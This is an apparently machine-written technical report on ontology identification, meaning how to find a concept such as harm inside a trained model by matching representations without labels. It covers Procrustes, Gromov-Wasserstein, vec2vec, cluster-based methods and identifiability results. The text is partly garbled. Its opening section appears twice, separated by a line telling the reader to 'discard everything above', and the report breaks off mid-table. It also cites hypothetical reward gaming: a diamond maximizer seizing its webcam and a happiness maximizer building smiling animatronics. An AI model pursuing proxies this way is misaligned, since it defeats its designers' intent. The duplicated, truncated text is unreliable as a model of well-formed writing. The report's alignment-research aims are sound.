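# Finding a chosen concept inside a trained model: matching representations without labels, and whether it could work for values

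## The problem of finding a concept in a model nobody designed

Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever corresponds to a human concept inside a model of the world that a machine has learned. An ontology here is the set of concepts and distinctions that a person or a model uses to represent the world. When engineers write a program by hand, they choose its ontology. A field in a hospital database, for example, holds a patient's age because someone decided that it would. A neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network does well on its training data. Nobody decides what any of those numbers stand for, so someone who wants to monitor the network's concept of harm, or base a prohibition on it, first has to find it.

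The usual example is diamond, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, worked through in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website of crowdsourced explanations. Suppose a programmer wants a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond can be defined about as precisely as anything, as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose also that the machine has unlimited computing power and can follow AIXI, an idealized design that tries every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and favors the ones that best predict what its sensors will record. After a while, some program predicts the machine's webcam feed very well. The programmer knows that the program's output is predicted webcam data, but everything between input and output is just numbers. Those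 numbers may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but the programmer doesn't know its format or which numbers represent carbon, and so cannot apply the definition of diamond.

If we reward the machine for webcam pictures of diamonds because that is the part we can read, it can earn the most reward by taking control of the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds.

Yudkowsky separates two difficulties. People may be wrong about what diamonds ultimately consist of, which he calls the unknown substrate. Even if they are right, they may not know how to find diamonds inside the machine's model, which he calls the unknown representation. A complete physics would remove only the first difficulty, and the second is the one that carries over to neural networks. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from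 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the problem generally: given a world model and goals specified in a different ontology, how can one locate the goals' ontology in the model, and which kinds of world model allow this at all? De Blanc (2011) had already pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that programmers can normally read an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent learned from experience.

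A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objected that the puzzle is an artifact of the toy example. On this view, only someone who writes a goal by hand into a fixed ontology has to search for carbon. A system that learns from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to can keep using the same learning mechanism when its model of physics changes. The objection seems correct about hand-written goals. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches a roughly similar plan, in which a large network first learns concepts from broad data about the world and later training gets it to value diamonds.

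That last sentence contains a stray drafting remark, so please discard everything above. The complete section follows.

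## The problem of finding a concept in a model nobody designed

Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever corresponds to a human concept inside a model of the world that a machine has learned. An ontology is the set of concepts and distinctions that a person or a model uses to represent the world. When engineers write a program by hand, they choose its ontology. For example, a field in a hospital database holds a patient's age because someone decided that it would. A neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network does well on its training data, and nobody decides what any of those numbers represent. Someone who wants to monitor the network's concept of harm, say, or base a prohibition on it, therefore has to search for that concept inside the network.

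The usual example is diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, worked through it in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website of crowdsourced explanations. Suppose a programmer wants a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond has about as precise a definition as anything, since it can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose also that computing power is unlimited, so the machine can follow AIXI, an idealized design that tries every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and favors the ones that best predict its sensor data. After a while, some program predicts the machine's webcam feed very well. The programmer understands the program's output because it is predicted webcam data, but everything between input and output is just numbers. Those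 numbers may include an atom-by-atom model of the room, but the programmer doesn't know its format or which numbers represent carbon, and so can't apply the definition of diamond.

If we settle for the readable part and reward the machine for webcam pictures of diamonds, the machine can do best by taking control of the webcam and showing it pictures.

Yudkowsky separates two difficulties. People may be wrong about what diamonds ultimately consist of (the unknown substrate), and even if they are right, they may not know how to find diamonds inside the machine's model (the unknown representation). A complete physics would not solve the second difficulty, which is the one that carries over to neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the problem in general form in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence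 Research Institute. They ask how to locate the ontology of someone's goals in a given world model when the goals were specified in a different ontology, and which kinds of world model allow this at all. De Blanc (2011) had already pointed out, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, that programmers can normally read an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent learned from experience.

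A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objected that the puzzle is an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argued that only someone who writes a goal by hand into a fixed ontology needs to search for carbon. A system that learns from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to can keep using the same learning mechanism when its model of physics changes. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches a roughly similar plan, in which a large network first learns concepts from broad data about the world and later training gets it to value diamonds. The objection looks correct for hand-written goals, but the search is still useful when a plan relies on training to attach a goal to a network's concept of diamond. The goal might have attached to sparkly stones in photographs instead, and one direct way to find out is to locate the concept.

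### Why harm is harder than diamond

Soares and Fallenstein chose diamond to leave philosophy aside. They note that human goals involve high-level notions such as "flourishing humans", which nobody has defined in terms of atomic structure. The same is true of value-relevant concepts in general, meaning those that a statement of human goals or moral limits would have to mention, such as harm, consent or honesty.

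The definition of harm is especially disputed. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act. They also quote the philosopher Bradley, who reviewed attempts to define the notion, called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, the most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if it leaves that person worse off than they would have been without it. There are rival definitions, and the choice between them changes who counts as harmed.

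Two analysts could agree on every physical fact about a group of patients and still disagree about how many of them a treatment harmed. Suppose a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, yet doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, and a natural explanation is that it causes less harm. Richens and his coauthors compare each treatment with no treatment. On their count, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares all three options at once and uses a different test of causation, which gives 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. The 16% matches the 20% of patients who die under Treatment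 1 multiplied by the 80% chance that Treatment 2 would have cured them.

Beckers and his coauthors defend a definition of harm that has a free parameter. An event causes harm, roughly, when it causes an outcome worse than some default, and people may disagree about the default. If two people dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanizing them, under this definition they disagree about the default. Beckers and his coauthors regard this as an advantage, and for a theory of harm it may well be one. But it means that the target of a search for harm inside a model depends partly on a choice about which people differ. Consent and honesty might depend less on such choices, but this would need to be shown.

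Even the concept of diamond has a small version of this problem. Yudkowsky asks whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count as carbon for a diamond maximizer. He compares this seemingly arbitrary question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, which has the same form and which few people would call arbitrary. Redrawing a moral category in terms of finer parts decides cases that nobody had considered, and the decision is itself a value judgment. The discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the search gets an understanding of human values if finding a concept already requires one. People's values may also depend on things in their own picture of the world that match nothing in the machine's, a possibility that *The Pointers Problem* develops.

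### Representations, directions and similarity matrices

A representation is the list of numbers that a model, or a brain recording, holds for an input. When the list stands for a whole word, text or image, researchers usually call it an embedding. The two invented models below show what a search has to work with. Each represents four substances, with two numbers per substance.

| | Model A | Model B |
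|---|---|---|
| graphite | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| diamond | (1, 5) | (−5, 1) |
| water | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| ice | (4, 5) | (−5, 4) |

Nobody could tell from the numbers (1, 5) alone that they represent diamond. But in model A, going from graphite to diamond raises the second number by 4, and so does going from water to ice. Both changes are from soft to hard, so model A represents hardness along a direction, which is a line in the space of representations along which a concept varies. Model B also has a hardness direction, but there the first number falls by 4. Someone who learned the direction in model A and applied the same change in model B would move graphite's representation toward water's.

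The distances between the points, however, are the same in both models. Graphite and diamond lie 4 apart, graphite and water 3, and diamond and water 5. The distances match because model B is model A after a quarter turn. Mathematicians call a rotation or reflection of this kind an orthogonal map. It changes the coordinates but keeps all distances and angles. A system's similarity matrix is a table of how close each of its items is to every other item. One can compute this matrix for each model separately, then look for the ordering of items that makes the two matrices agree. This method is called unpaired matching, and it uses only the internal structure of each model to find which items correspond.

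It fails with these four items because the points form a rectangle. Flipping the rectangle over swaps diamond with graphite and ice with water but leaves every distance unchanged, so nothing in the two tables distinguishes the correct match from one that pairs every hard thing with a soft one. The same mistake with harmful and harmless would be serious. Adding glass, at (2, 5) in model A and (−5, 2) in model B, breaks the symmetry, because glass lies 1 from diamond, 2 from ice, about 4.1 from graphite and about 4.5 from water. Only one matching of the five items preserves all the distances.

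A representation in a real model contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the representations of two models typically differ by more than a rotation, so their tables agree only approximately. Experiments are needed to find out whether the tables still share enough structure for matching.

### What "without labels" can leave out

Researchers describe quite different methods as working without labels, and it helps to ask which kind of help a given method does without.

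A pair is two representations, one from each system, that someone knows to come from the same item. In the example, (1, 5) in model A and (−5, 1) in model B form a pair. Pairs make matching easy because two of them are enough to work out the quarter turn.

An anchor is an item that someone shows to both models as a shared reference point, without saying which concept it illustrates. Each anchor still gives one matched pair, so anchors differ from labeled pairs mostly in what people have to know and how they use the result. Suppose someone feeds the same three unlabeled photographs to both models, and they happen to show glass, graphite and water. In model A, a fourth item lies at distances 1, 4 and 5 from the photographs. Its counterpart in model B is whatever lies at those same distances from them, and nobody has to know what the photographs show to find it.

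Nobody has yet found diamond, because the fourth item has a counterpart but no name. Naming it takes a concept label, which is a person's mark of whether an example shows the target concept (the human concept being searched for). Matching can carry a concept from a system where someone has already located it to one where nobody has, so a method may use no labels in the new model and still depend on labels in the old one. Labels can also mislead. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells a parable about a classifier that was meant to spot tanks among trees. The photographers took the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the pictures without them on a sunny one. The classifier did very well on pictures held back from training but badly on new ones, because it had learned brightness, which fitted the correct labels as well as the presence of tanks did.

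The importance of working without each kind of help depends on the systems being matched. If two models take the same inputs, anchors are easy to get by running the same ten thousand sentences through both. Two languages may offer no anchors at all, since a pair such as German *Hund* and English *dog* is already part of the translation being sought. Two archives of brain recordings may come from people who saw different pictures, years apart, and who can't be brought back. Matching two neural networks can therefore be easier, in this respect, than matching languages or brains with no shared items. Matching a person with a model falls somewhere in between. People can read the same sentences as a model and rate how similar they are, which supplies anchors but takes the readers' time. Labels for harm are harder to get, because the readers will disagree about the cases that matter. Work on eliciting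 latent knowledge, which tries to find what a model represents internally even where its answers do not reflect it, often searches a single model without using a second system.

### Five conditions for success

Five conditions must hold for anyone to rely on a method for finding the concept of harm in any trained model.

1. The concept exists in the model. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a University of Chicago fellowship, gives a reason for doubt: there may be many ways of carving up reality, and which one a system uses may depend on its needs and its architecture. The essay expects everyday perceptual concepts such as dogs and tables, once a system has them, to stay recognizable as the system grows more capable, and expects theoretical concepts to drift away from human ones. Harm does not fit comfortably in either group.

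2. Structure singles it out. The concept may be present and still have a double, as diamond did in the rectangle. Nor does the double have to be a mirror image. "Harmful" and "what people would call harmful" apply to nearly all the same cases, and could have nearly the same neighbors.

3. The method finds it. A unique best match is no use to someone who cannot compute it. Five items allow 120 possible matchings, which one can check by hand. Twenty items allow about 2.4 quintillion, so practical methods have to take shortcuts, and a shortcut can end at a wrong answer that looks better than everything near it.

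4. Someone can check that the method found it. A commenter in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* observes that people do learn one another's concepts from very few examples, and can tell when somebody has "got it". They do this by talking, and by trusting the other person's answers to some extent. With a model it is less clear what would play that role, particularly for a concept on which the checkers differ among themselves.

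5. It stays correct when people rely on it. Soares imagines programmers who inspect a system's first world model and write a tool that correctly picks out the atoms in it. The system then develops nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no primitive atoms. The tool finds no carbon, and the system becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes. What it does now depends on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms are hiding somewhere. Arbital's article expects trouble of this sort well before any new physics, as soon as a system hits on a more efficient way to represent what it already models. And the model need not change at all for a concept to fail. Soares also discusses a proposal to have a machine maximize the signs of human happiness that a trained recognizer detects. The recognizer might work perfectly well on people, but the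 cheapest way to satisfy it in bulk would be to manufacture small animatronic figures that smile.

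## How two sets of representations are matched without pairs

The two unknowns in matching two systems are the pairing of their items and the map from one system's coordinates to the other's. Either is easy to compute once the other is known. Unpaired matching is hard because both are unknown at the start.

### When half of the answer is known

Suppose the pairs are known. Let X be a table with one row for each item's representation in system A, and let Y hold the representations of the same items in system B, in the same order. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the rows of X as close as possible to the rows of Y:

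$$\min_{Q}\ \|XQ - Y\|^2$$

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared entries. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) explain in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* that this problem can be solved exactly, without trial and error. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product $USV^\top$ of an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes, and another orthogonal map. Applying it to $X^\top Y$ and leaving out the stretch gives the solution, $Q = UV^\top$. In the earlier example of the four substances, the pairs for graphite and diamond give a matrix $X^\top Y$ with rows (−6, 2) and (−26, 6). Leaving out its stretch gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the quarter turn.

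The restriction to orthogonal maps matters because a map that could bend space freely would fit almost any pairing, right or wrong. A good fit would then be no evidence that the pairing was correct.

If the map is known but the pairs are not, we can apply the map to every item of A and then find the one-to-one assignment to items of B with the smallest total squared distance. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of items, so large vocabularies need an approximation.

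### Guessing pairs and refitting the map

Wasserstein Procrustes puts the two halves together:

$$\min_{Q}\ \min_{P}\ \|XQ - PY\|^2$$

Here P is a permutation that reorders the rows of Y, so it represents a guess at the pairs. A simple procedure starts from some map, finds the best pairs for it, refits the map to those pairs, and repeats. The matching error never rises, so the procedure eventually settles. But each step is the best one only given the result of the step before, and Grave and colleagues report that this simple alternation quickly ends in bad solutions, even on small problems.

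Their own version draws a random batch of 500 words from each language, matches the two batches under the current map, moves the map a small step toward those matches, and repeats with new batches. The batch size doubles twice during the run. Most words in a batch have no translation in the other batch, so many of the temporary pairs are similar words rather than translations. English–Spanish accuracy rose from 68.5% with batches of 100 to 76.3% with batches of 1,600, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a word's translation.

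Once the map is fixed, matching each point to its nearest neighbor in the other system is not quite accurate enough. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some points, called hubs, lie close to a disproportionate number of others, so they are matched too often. A common correction scores a candidate pair by twice its cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way), minus each member's average similarity to its nearest neighbors in the other system. This lowers the scores of hubs because their average similarity is high.

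### Comparing distances instead of positions

Gromov-Wasserstein matching does without the map. It relies only on distances within each system, as the two tables of the previous section did. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, applied it to languages. Write $C_{ik}$ for the distance between items i and k in A, and $C'_{jl}$ for the distance between items j and l in B. If i corresponds to j and k to l, these two distances should agree. The method therefore minimizes the total disagreement:

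$$\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{i,j,k,l} (C_{ik} - C'_{jl})^2\ \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}$$

$\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight on matching i with j. An item may spread its weight over several partners, but its total weight is fixed. No term compares a point in A with a point in B, so rotating either set doesn't affect the matching, and the two sets can have different numbers of coordinates.

This optimization is harder because each term multiplies two matches together, so the objective can have many local minima. If every item must have exactly one partner, this is a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola approach it through a series of easier problems. They use the current weights to compute a provisional penalty for matching each i with each j, solve the resulting assignment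 problem with soft matches, and repeat. They ran this on up to 20,000 words per language on a personal computer, then used the soft matches in a single Procrustes step to get a map for the remaining words.

The two methods are closer than they look. For any fixed guess P, the best orthogonal map leaves a cost that depends on the guess only through the singular values of $X^\top P Y$, which are the stretch factors in S. The larger their sum, the lower the cost. Grave and colleagues replace this sum by the sum of the squares, because it is cheaper to compute. The quantity to maximize then becomes

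$$\mathrm{tr}(K_Y P^\top K_X P), \qquad K_X = XX^\top,\quad K_Y = YY^\top$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the similarity matrices of the two systems. The coordinates have dropped out, and what is left is again a quadratic assignment problem.

### Three points by hand

System A has three items with distances ab = 3, ac = 4 and bc = 5. System B has items a′, b′ and c′, and the correct matching pairs a with a′, b with b′ and c with c′. The cost of a matching is the sum, over the three pairs of items, of the squared difference between the distance in A and the distance in B. Up to a constant factor, this is the Gromov-Wasserstein cost for one-to-one matchings. Three items allow only six matchings, so we can try them all.

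| a, b, c go to | B is an exact copy | Both systems have ab = ac = 4, bc = 5 | B has a′b′ = 3.6, a′c′ = 3.4, b′c′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a′, b′, c′ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| a′, c′, b′ | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| b′, a′, c′ | 2 | 2 | 3.92 |
| c′, b′, a′ | 8 | 2 | 6.32 |
| b′, c′, a′ | 6 | 2 | 6.72 |
| c′, a′, b′ | 6 | 2 | 3.12 |

If B is an exact copy, only the correct matching has zero cost.

If two distances are equal, the correct matching ties with the one that swaps b and c. Symmetry causes this failure, as it did with the rectangle of substances, and more computing power does not fix it.

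The last column shows distortion. B's distances differ from A's by at most 0.6, and no two of B's distances are equal. The correct matching costs (3 − 3.6)² + (4 − 3.4)² + (5 − 5)² = 0.72. The swap costs (3 − 3.4)² + (4 − 3.6)² + (5 − 5)² = 0.32, less than half as much, so the method returns the swap. There is no tie to indicate a problem. The search covered every possible matching, so it did not cause the error, and a better optimizer would only find the wrong matching more reliably.

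Matching can fail in this way even when two tables agree quite well overall. The distances in the last column have a correlation of about 0.80 with the correct pairing and 0.92 with the swap. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) found the same problem at a larger scale in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They matched people's similarity ratings of 93 colors with the distances in LAB, a standard color space. The correctly paired tables had a rank correlation of 0.71, but unpaired matching got only 4.3% of the colors right, where chance is about 1.1%. Ratings from the language model GPT-4 correlated only slightly better with people's, at 0.77, yet the method matched 91.4% of those colors correctly.

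A search can also get stuck at a poor solution even when the distances match exactly. Suppose the second system in the three-point example is again an exact copy of the first, and both lie in the plane with a at (0, 0), b at (3, 0) and c at (0, 4). If Wasserstein Procrustes starts from the reflection that swaps the two coordinates, it sends b to (0, 3) and c to (4, 0). Then b is 1 away from c′ and c is 1 away from b′, so the best assignment pairs b with c′ and c with b′, at a total cost of 2. Refitting the map to these pairs gives the same reflection, so the procedure stops there. Had it started from the identity map, it would have found a matching with zero cost at once.

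All three failures produce a wrong matching. Someone who knows the right matching can tell them apart by computing its objective value, the quantity the method tries to minimize. If this value is lower than that of the matching the method returned, the search got stuck. If it is higher, the cause is distortion, and if the two values are equal, the cause is symmetry. Researchers can run this check on a benchmark, where they know the pairs, but not on a real unpaired problem. Repeated runs still give partial information there. If a run reaches a lower value than earlier ones, the earlier runs were stuck, and two different matchings with equally low values suggest a symmetry, but no comparable check reveals distortion.

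### Why the starting guess matters

With three items, one can avoid a bad start by trying every possible pairing. With thousands of items, the method searches only among solutions close to its first guess, so that guess determines which solution it reaches. Errors then reinforce themselves, because wrong pairs produce a wrong map, and the wrong map places those same pairs close together.

Starting from a neutral guess, which matches every item of A equally with every item of B, does not help. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* that each item of A then has the average of all items in B as its partner. Researchers normally center their data first, which makes that average zero, so the first Procrustes step has nothing to fit.

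Grave and colleagues tested how much a better starting point improves the matching. They trained pairs of English word-embedding models that differed in one respect, so that every word's true match was known. They then ran their algorithm from either a random start or the solution to an easier version of the problem. In the easier version, P may be a soft matching and the function being minimized has a single valley, so the starting point doesn't matter. The table gives accuracy on words ranked 5,000 to 10,000 by frequency.

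| What differed between the two models | Random start | Start from the easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 70% | 100% |
| Training text | 62% | 100% |
| Size of the context window | 39% | 98.7% |
| Training algorithm | 59% | 98.5% |

In the last row, the solution to the easier problem had a matching accuracy of zero, but it was still close enough to the correct solution for the full algorithm to get there from it. This is encouraging, since it suggests that the starting point doesn't have to be accurate. However, the test was mild, because all the models learned from English news and the distortion between them was small compared with the distortion in the problems this report considers.

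The usual alternative is to repeat the search many times. Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 optimizations with different starts and settings and kept the result with the lowest objective value. This guards against a stuck search if some of the starts are good, but it doesn't help when distortion gives the wrong matching the lowest value.

### Adversarial training with cycle consistency

Another family of methods never constructs a list of pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *vec2vec*, which translates text embeddings from one model's space into another's. A small network maps an embedding from either space into a common intermediate space, a shared network processes it there, and another small network maps the result into either space. $F_1$ denotes the translation from the first space to the second, and $F_2$ denotes the reverse.

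Training pits these networks against others called discriminators. A discriminator receives a mixture of translated embeddings and genuine ones from the target space. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart and the translator to make the discriminator fail. If this works, the translated embeddings form a cloud with the same overall shape as the genuine ones. The two sets don't have to come from the same texts, which is an advantage over methods that assume each item has a partner in the other set.

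But the clouds can coincide while the individual points are in the wrong places. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial objective alone does not guarantee that a translation preserves meaning, and they add three penalties. Reconstruction asks that an embedding survive a trip into the intermediate space and back out into its own space. Cycle consistency asks the same of a trip to the other space and back:

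$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over embeddings x from the first space and y from the second. The last penalty, vector space preservation, discourages translations that change the pairwise relationships between embeddings.

Cycle consistency rules out translations that lose information, such as one that sends b and c to the same point, but it doesn't rule out a swap. In the example with an exact copy of the triangle, $F_1$ could send b to c′ and c to b′ while $F_2$ does the reverse. The translated points would coincide with the genuine ones, so a discriminator couldn't tell them apart, and every round trip would return to its starting point. Only the penalty on pairwise relationships counts against this translation, because the swap changes which item is 3 away from a and which is 4 away. In the triangle with two equal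 sides, even that penalty is zero. This family of methods therefore has the same problems with symmetry and distortion as the others. Its search is also less dependable because adversarial training is unstable, which is why Jha and colleagues trained from several starting points and kept the best run.

### Matching cluster centers first

The methods above look for a match among all items at once, while *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) starts with a much smaller problem. It also uses embeddings of different sentences in the two systems, so no sentence has an exact partner. Dar expects the broad themes of the texts to recur, and these should show up as clusters.

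The procedure centers each set of embeddings, scales every embedding to length 1, and groups each set into a few dozen clusters without reference to the other set. It then computes the cosine similarity between every two cluster centers within a system, which gives a small similarity matrix $S^A$ for one system and $S^B$ for the other. The centers are matched by the ordering π that makes the two tables agree best:

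$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\ S^B_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}$$

This is again a quadratic assignment problem, but a small one. Dar's solver improves a matching through local changes. A single run is often not good enough, so Dar runs it 30 times and keeps the ordering with the highest score.

The matched centers then serve as anchors, like the unlabeled photographs in the previous section, except that here the method has to infer which anchors correspond. The method describes each embedding by its similarities to all the centers. These descriptions are comparable across the two systems, so the method can give each embedding in A an artificial partner, which is the average of the embeddings in B whose descriptions are most similar to its own. Procrustes fits a first map to these pairs. Clustering is also partly random, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching several times and joins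 the descriptions before looking for partners.

The method then refines the map in a way that resembles Wasserstein Procrustes. In each of 50 to 100 rounds, it maps a sample of A into B, averages each mapped point's nearest neighbors in B, refits the map to those averages, and moves the old map part of the way toward the new one. Finally, it re-clusters B, starting from A's mapped centers, and fits the map to the two sets of centers. Dar found that doing this last step once helps, but repeating it makes the result slightly worse.

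GeoWarP, the method of Schnaus and colleagues, keeps the clustering but uses a stronger solver to match the centers. It matches 30 clusters at a time, averages the results of 30 repetitions, turns that average into pairs of individual items, and finishes with 100 rounds of Wasserstein Procrustes. Schnaus and colleagues compared several starting points before any refinement, scoring each by FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that are closer than the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

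| Starting guess | Two text models | Images and captions | Two kinds of cell measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein from a random start | 0.455 | 0.432 | 0.209 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein from a uniform start | 0.527 | 0.316 | 0.222 |
| Cluster centers, Dar's solver, 30 clusters | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Cluster centers, stronger solver | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.216 |

In the first column, the search seems to have got stuck. The two text models evidently share enough structure for a perfect match, yet Gromov-Wasserstein on individual items performed at chance or barely above it. In the last column, the starting point made almost no difference, which suggests that something other than the search limited the result.

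Clusters help because averaging over many items removes some of the distortion that affects individual ones, and because a problem with 30 centers is small enough for a good solver. On a benchmark that matches classes of images with classes of text, GeoWarP's solver found the provably best matching for up to 40 classes, so the search getting stuck is hardly a concern at that size. But matching the centers correctly only brings a concept such as harm into roughly the right region of the other system. The refinement then has to separate it from its neighbors using finer distances, which the two systems are less likely to share.

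### Why a low cost does not prove a correct match

A low cost is some evidence that a match is correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that as the cost fell during their runs, translation accuracy rose almost in step, although the method had no access to that accuracy. In the comparison between people and GPT-4, the runs with low cost also tended to match many colors. When two systems share their structure, it is reasonable to prefer the solution with the lower cost.

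It is hard to know whether the two sets share a similar geometry. Any two sets of points have a best matching, even if they are unrelated, and no general threshold separates a good enough fit from a poor one. Schnaus and colleagues found that GeoWarP's success depends strongly on how similar the two systems' geometry is. Checking that similarity in advance would be useful, but the standard measures need paired items. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two systems are similar enough to match.

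With more than two systems, one can check whether the maps between them agree. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) did this in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, using brain recordings from eight people. Dar's procedure reached different solutions from different random seeds, some of them poor, so they computed ten candidate maps for each ordered pair of people. They then chose the combination in which mapping from one person to a second and then to a third came closest to mapping directly from the first to the third. This selection used no shared images, and it is a good way to filter out searches that got stuck at poor solutions, because maps with unrelated errors rarely agree.

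The check does not detect errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose each person's representations contain the symmetric triangle, and every map into or out of person 2 swaps b and c. Going from person 1 to person 3 through person 2 swaps them twice, which puts them back in place and agrees exactly with the direct map. All the maps are then consistent, even though person 2's b and c are matched incorrectly.

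One known pair can be enough to identify the correct matching, depending on which pair it is. If we know that b goes with b′, the correct matching fits best among those that remain, in both the symmetric and the distorted triangle. Knowing that a goes with a′ doesn't help in either triangle, because the correct matching and the swap both pair a with a′.

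## What the theorems guarantee and what they leave open

Unpaired matching works only if two systems have similar geometry, and nobody can yet confirm that from unpaired data. A proof that their geometry must be similar would make this check unnecessary. The closest results concern identifiability. A representation is identifiable if the data determine it up to a stated kind of transformation, so the representations of any two perfect learners can differ only by a transformation of that kind.

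### Models that make exactly the same predictions

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its last step multiplies its final representation of the text so far, f(x), by a vector g(y) for each token y. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

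Many image classifiers have the same last step, with class labels in place of tokens. Suppose a second model, with its own f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and compare the other tokens with it. The denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

The second model must produce the same number from its own vectors. If a representation contains M numbers, we can write this equation for M different tokens and make the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and so

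$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

A does not depend on x, so one linear map relates the two models' representations of every text. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this theorem, which comes from earlier work. The theorem requires diversity, meaning that the representations do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and neither do the token differences. This is possible only when a model has more tokens than its representations have dimensions, as language models normally do. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

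Any concept that a linear probe can detect in one model can therefore be detected equally well by a linear probe in the other. For example, if a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x) shows whether a text describes harm, some weighted sum of the numbers in f′(x) shows it equally well.

### When predictions are only close

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of the difference, and it is zero when the predictions agree. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not ensure similar representations. They build a second model from a first by shuffling its label vectors and moving each input's representation along with its label. They then lengthen the label vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001.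 The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

This can happen because a confident model gives almost all the probability to one label. The order of the other labels then has little effect on the predictions, but it still affects the geometry.

Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one classifier, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. I would not rely heavily on this example, though.

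Their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their predictions differed substantially even though they performed equally well. Ten classes also have little room in two dimensions.

The follow-up paper *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close enough, a linear map must nearly relate their representations. Log distance gives this guarantee because logits keep the information about unlikely labels that the KL divergence mostly ignores. If every label's probability is always at least τ, a small KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but the limit on the squared distance is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

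The same paper tests how this applies to concepts. A teacher network learned to recognize 33 classes of birds in synthetic images, along with 33 attributes such as crest color. Student networks then learned to imitate the teacher's class predictions, and the researchers trained linear probes to read the attributes from each network.

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of attribute probes |
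|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student matching probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
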